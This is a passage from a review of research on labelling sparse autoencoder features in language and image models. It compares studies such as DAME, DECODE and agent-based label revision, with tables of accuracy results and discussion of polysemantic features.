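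Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured more directly what is lost when text replaces images. For each of 1,000 SAE features of image models, they used five pairs of new images that the underlying model represented similarly but that activated the feature very differently. GPT-5.6 Terra had to pick the image in each pair that activated the feature more, using either the feature's top images, with the active regions marked, or a text it had written after seeing the top images. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table gives the results for DINOv3, one of the two image models.

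| Images | Text only | Top images | Top images and low-activation images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Birds (NABirds) | 62.8% | 66.3% | 73.0% |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.0% | 64.3% | 70.3% |
| Cars | 61.5% | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | 74.1% | 74.7% | 76.9% |

The images did better than the text on every dataset. On cars, the images scored 17.4 points above chance and the text 11.5, so the text lost about a third of the images' advantage over guessing. On ImageNet, the text kept nearly all of it, and the 0.6-point gap could be noise, because each figure has a standard error of at least 0.6 points. The results for SigLIP 2, the other image model, followed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.7 to 4.1 points.

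This is the best available measure of what a written summary loses, but it doesn't show that the text omitted whole concepts. The losses were largest for birds and cars, where features often differ in small visual details that are hard to describe. ImageNet's categories are broader and easier to name. Gu and colleagues didn't try describing each top image separately, which might have kept some of that detail.

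Adding images with low activations helped more than replacing the text with the top images did. It raised accuracy by 2.2 to 6.7 points on DINOv3, presumably because the contrast shows which details affect the feature's activation. Gu and colleagues don't report results for text written from both sets of images, so it's unclear how much of that gain would remain with a text label.

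## Whether sparse autoencoder features remove the problem

Sparse autoencoders might make the choice between one summary and many descriptions unimportant, but only for features that have one meaning. A single summary of such a feature leaves out no other meaning, and nobody needs to group the exemplars first.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, the five labels for each Gemma 2 SAE feature were unusually alike. That seems to fit the argument, but similar labels don't show that a feature has only one meaning, and these labels predicted activations slightly worse than chance.

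### Dominance and the DAME test

Zhang and Wang tested the features themselves, sampling more than 28,000 from over 600 SAEs. They were particularly interested in the features that contribute most to a layer's activations. The dominance of feature i on input x is its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

A feature's dominance on an input is its share of the total activation, so three features active at 6, 3 and 1 have dominances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its mean dominance is the average over many inputs. These SAEs have thousands of features, yet the ten that activate most often make up 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median SAE, and more than 30% in some. A misleading label on one of these features does more damage than one on a rare feature, but an ordinary average over features counts both equally.

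Zhang and Wang's test, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), therefore sorts features into quarters by mean dominance and samples 20 from each. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, writes a one-sentence label for each feature from the 20 sequences that activate it most. The test then takes three groups of 20 from the remaining sequences, with high, middle and low activations. Mistral 7B is also the judge. It receives the label and one sequence from each group, and has to rank the three by how strongly they activate the feature. A feature's score is the share of 20 such rankings that are entirely correct. Guessing would give about 17%.

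The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, and the rest averaged 64.1%. The gap stayed at about two points when Zhang and Wang compared features that activate about equally often. The gap is small, and about a third of the SAEs didn't show it. It was largest, at 5.9 points, for the BatchTopK design. Two other designs, Gated and JumpReLU, showed no significant difference, possibly because their settings left many features active at once.

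The gap is also less consistent in larger models. It appeared in 75% of the SAEs tested on Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those tested on three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, no more than expected by chance.

### What a low DAME score means

A low score doesn't show that a feature has several meanings. Zhang and Wang say that DAME tests how well a label predicts activations and doesn't count the concepts behind them. Take the earlier invented unit, for which 70% of activating inputs contain concept A and 30% contain B, all with similar activations. Suppose the low group doesn't activate the unit, and the judge applies the label perfectly and guesses when sequences seem equal. With the label "A or B", the judge gets the order right 50% of the time, because it can't separate the high and middle sequences. With the label "A", it gets the order right 36.5% of the time. Leaving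 out B therefore lowers the score by 13.5 percentage points, but even the complete label loses 50 points for leaving out what makes the activation strong or weak.

A published label about XML tags and attributes sounds like a single topic but scored 0, while another that lists conjunctions, prepositions and modal verbs scored 0.9.

A further check casts doubt on whether hidden concepts explain much of the dominance gap. On two SAEs where DAME showed gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, a yes-or-no test of the same features showed almost no gap. Zhang and Wang, who chose these SAEs because of their DAME gaps, take this as a sign that yes-or-no tests miss the problem, but an omitted concept should lower a yes-or-no score too. Perhaps the labels of dominant features identify the right inputs about as well as other labels do, but predict less accurately how strongly each input activates the feature.

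Zhang and Wang found more direct evidence of mixed features in artificial data, whose concepts they knew in advance. They trained 105 SAEs on activations generated from 128 concepts. For each feature, they used half of the data to find the best-matching single concept and the best-matching pair of concepts joined by "or", then measured both matches on the other half.

| Features | Correlation with best single concept | Correlation with best "or" pair |
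|---|---:|---:|
| Most dominant quarter | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| The rest | 0.27 | 0.36 |

On average, an either-or label described these features better than a single concept did, especially the dominant ones. However, the SAEs recovered the concepts badly. Features averaged about 0.1 on a scale where 0 means that a feature is unrelated to its best-matching concept and 1 means that it activates only when that concept is present. SAEs trained on real language models may do better, so this shows that SAE training can produce either-or features, but not how common they are.

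Zhang and Wang also found that dominant features have more near-duplicates, meaning features that add almost the same direction when the SAE rebuilds the layer's activations. In the median SAE, a feature in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many as the average feature. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one feature activates on "the" and another on possessives, but adding either feature's direction to the model's activations usually raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word. Labels that accurately described when each feature activates would give a reader no reason to suspect that the two have similar effects.

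### Whether longer labels help

The 15-word limit on labels might have forced the explainer to leave things out. To test this, Zhang and Wang also asked for labels of up to 30 and up to 60 words for 2,240 features from 28 SAEs. The table gives the results, with the gap in percentage points.

| Word limit in the prompt | Average length written | Accuracy, all features | Dominant quarter minus the rest | SAEs with lower accuracy in the dominant quarter |
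|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 23.0 words | 57.3% | −4.53 | 21 of 28 |
| 30 | 29.3 words | 58.9% | −4.05 | 20 of 28 |
| 60 | 35.5 words | 60.2% | −4.78 | 23 of 28 |

Longer labels helped a little overall, but dominant features still scored lower than the others. If they scored lower because a short label had no room for all their concepts, extra words should have helped them more than other features. There was no sign of this, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a benefit of up to about two points for the dominant quarter.

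The experiment is much weaker evidence about very short labels, because Mistral exceeded the 15-word limit and wrote 23 words on average. That is enough to name two unrelated concepts, since "Socrates, or Los Angeles" takes only four words. Many of the labels discussed earlier have one to five words, a length the experiment didn't test. The explainer also worked from a feature's 20 strongest sequences regardless of label length, so even a 60-word label would miss a second concept that appeared only at lower activations.

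A better explainer didn't remove the gap either. On six SAEs, Zhang and Wang tried every combination of Mistral 7B and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, as explainer and judge. The average gap was 11.3 points with Mistral in both roles and 18.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol in both, but only 3.3 and 4.0 in the mixed pairings. The gap was in the same direction in all four pairings, but its size varied too much to say whether a better explainer helps. These six SAEs also aren't typical, since the average gap in the main test was 2.3 points.

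### The feature or the explainer

A bad label can come from an explainer that missed a pattern or from a feature that has no clear pattern to describe. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool to tell these two causes apart and had three interpretability researchers use it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the tool had 20 exemplars from across the activation range, labels from three explainers, and detection, fuzzing and embedding scores for every label. The three researchers first looked for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, then judged whether the labels fitted the exemplars, and then decided what caused each failure.

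| Category | Source of the failure | Features, range across the three experts |
|---|---|---:|
| Well explained | None | 7,319–8,403 |
| Noisy activation: no coherent pattern | SAE | 7,123–7,613 |
| Missed syntax: labels omit a shared word form | Explainer | 70–1,187 |
| Missed context: labels omit a shared topic or tone | Explainer | 243–731 |
| Incoherent splitting: two features divide a concept arbitrarily | SAE | 18–57 |

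All three experts therefore attributed most failures to the SAE. But each expert sorted only 85 to 106 features into these categories by hand, and classifiers trained on their decisions sorted the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' and the classifiers' decisions with a reference set that one of the team had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifiers only 0.23 to 0.29. The table's counts in the thousands are therefore rough estimates.

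The decisions made by hand support the same conclusion, however. Excluding the pairs, the experts recorded 81 failures and attributed 61 to noisy activation. The tool had steered them towards typical and ambiguous features, so the features they reviewed aren't a random sample.

The table's main limitation for the question of hidden concepts is that it has no category for polysemantic features. An expert who saw passages about Socrates and passages about Los Angeles might reasonably find no common pattern and choose "noisy activation". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features may need their own category. For noisy features, they recommend retraining the SAE and say that better prompts would not fix the problem. That makes sense if the activations are mostly noise. But if a feature responds to two clear concepts, grouping the exemplars or allowing "or" in the label could describe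 it without retraining. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 7,000 features labelled noisy are like that.

One of the arbitrary splits includes a feature that seems simple but can be misread in another way. It activates on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. No exemplar of the "sta" feature could show this exception, so neither a joint summary nor separate descriptions would mention it. One of the experts found it by comparing the two features.

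Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a report on the forum LessWrong, found more faults in the labels themselves. They checked labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The labels came from Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labelling pipeline, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as explainer. Nineteen of the 50 failed:

- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the feature's inputs when its effect on the model's output would have explained it better.
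- Three were unclear or too long.
- Two were factually wrong.

These categories describe faults in labels, so they can't show how often the SAE caused them. The difference from the DECODE results may come largely from how each team defined failure. One of the overlong labels is a good argument for summarising. It used 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, when the pattern was "temporal information in formal event announcements".

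A feature may also have more than one meaning because the inputs that activate it can express a different concept from the words it promotes. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 215 features for which they had reliable descriptions of both. In 70.7% of cases, the two descriptions expressed different concepts. Most of these pairs were related, such as tourism and the names of holiday destinations. Only about 7% had no established connection, such as a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst". A label based on exemplars may therefore fully describe what activates a feature but give little information about what the feature does.

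### Experts, an agent and the standard pipeline

Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent that could examine weaker activations, write test sentences, change a feature's activation and revise its label. They compared its labels with Delphi's and with those of human interpretability researchers, who could also test prompts and change activations. The headline scores are 58% for the researchers, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the researchers' score is a detection score, while the other two are averages over three tests. The table compares scores of the same kind, on 27 features.

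| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne see this as weak evidence that the quality of SAE features limits how well any label can score. The experts' results don't support that very well, because their labels covered edge cases and effects on the output, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also the judge, seems to have had trouble applying them. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A judge that applied the longer label correctly would still accept every passage with "so far", so the extra phrases shouldn't have lowered the score by nearly 40 points. If the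 feature does respond to "to date", the label that left it out scored higher.

A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi, so they could be improved on too. Some of the script's advantage could be luck from choosing the best of several scores.

The variation between features fits the idea of a limit somewhat better. The best score from any of the three methods averaged 91.6% for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activation, and 76.7% for features where no token accounted for more than a tenth. Each group had only five features, though, and a feature that responds to many different tokens might still have one abstract meaning.

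### What testing adds to the exemplars

An agent can rule out a label that fits a fixed set of exemplars by testing it on new sentences. One feature's exemplars suggested the label "video", so Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent wrote sentences about music videos. These didn't activate the feature, which turned out to be about recorded evidence. Separate descriptions of the exemplars could all have mentioned video, and the exemplars gave no reason to leave it out of a joint summary.

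Liu and colleagues' agent does this more systematically. It writes prompts that should activate the feature if its label is right, along with prompts on neighbouring topics that shouldn't, and revises the label for up to ten rounds. Each label's score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two kinds of prompt. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, revision raised the score from 82.1% to 91.4%. An earlier agent, SAGE, scored 78.3%. The comparison with the agent's own first labels is more informative than the one with SAGE, because it holds the model and the starting exemplars fixed. But some of the gain may be luck, since the agent uses these scores to choose which round to keep.

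Like other tests that generate inputs from a label, this one can't detect a concept the label omits, even though it includes prompts on neighbouring topics. Revision might also remove a concept that an earlier label included. When too few of the prompts activate the feature, one of the agent's standard fixes is to narrow the label to the token pattern it has observed. That is sensible when the label is too vague, but if the feature mixes several concepts, the narrower label might name only one of them.

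An agent that pursues a score can also stop investigating too early. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent flagged one feature as possibly polysemantic and tested four theories about it. It then made 45 attempts to reword the label, for a gain of about 2%, without testing anything further.

Liu and colleagues have another tool that seems better suited to finding a missing concept. It puts each token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the feature. For a single feature, this took about an eighth of the processing needed to scan a text collection. In at least one case it found activating tokens that were missing from the available exemplars. After revision, labels that started from this evidence scored 88.5%, lower than those that started from ordinary exemplars. One short template also can't reveal a concept that takes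 a whole sentence to express. But the search doesn't depend on an existing label, so "Socrates" and "Angeles" could both turn up, and the agent can investigate any activating token that doesn't fit the current label.
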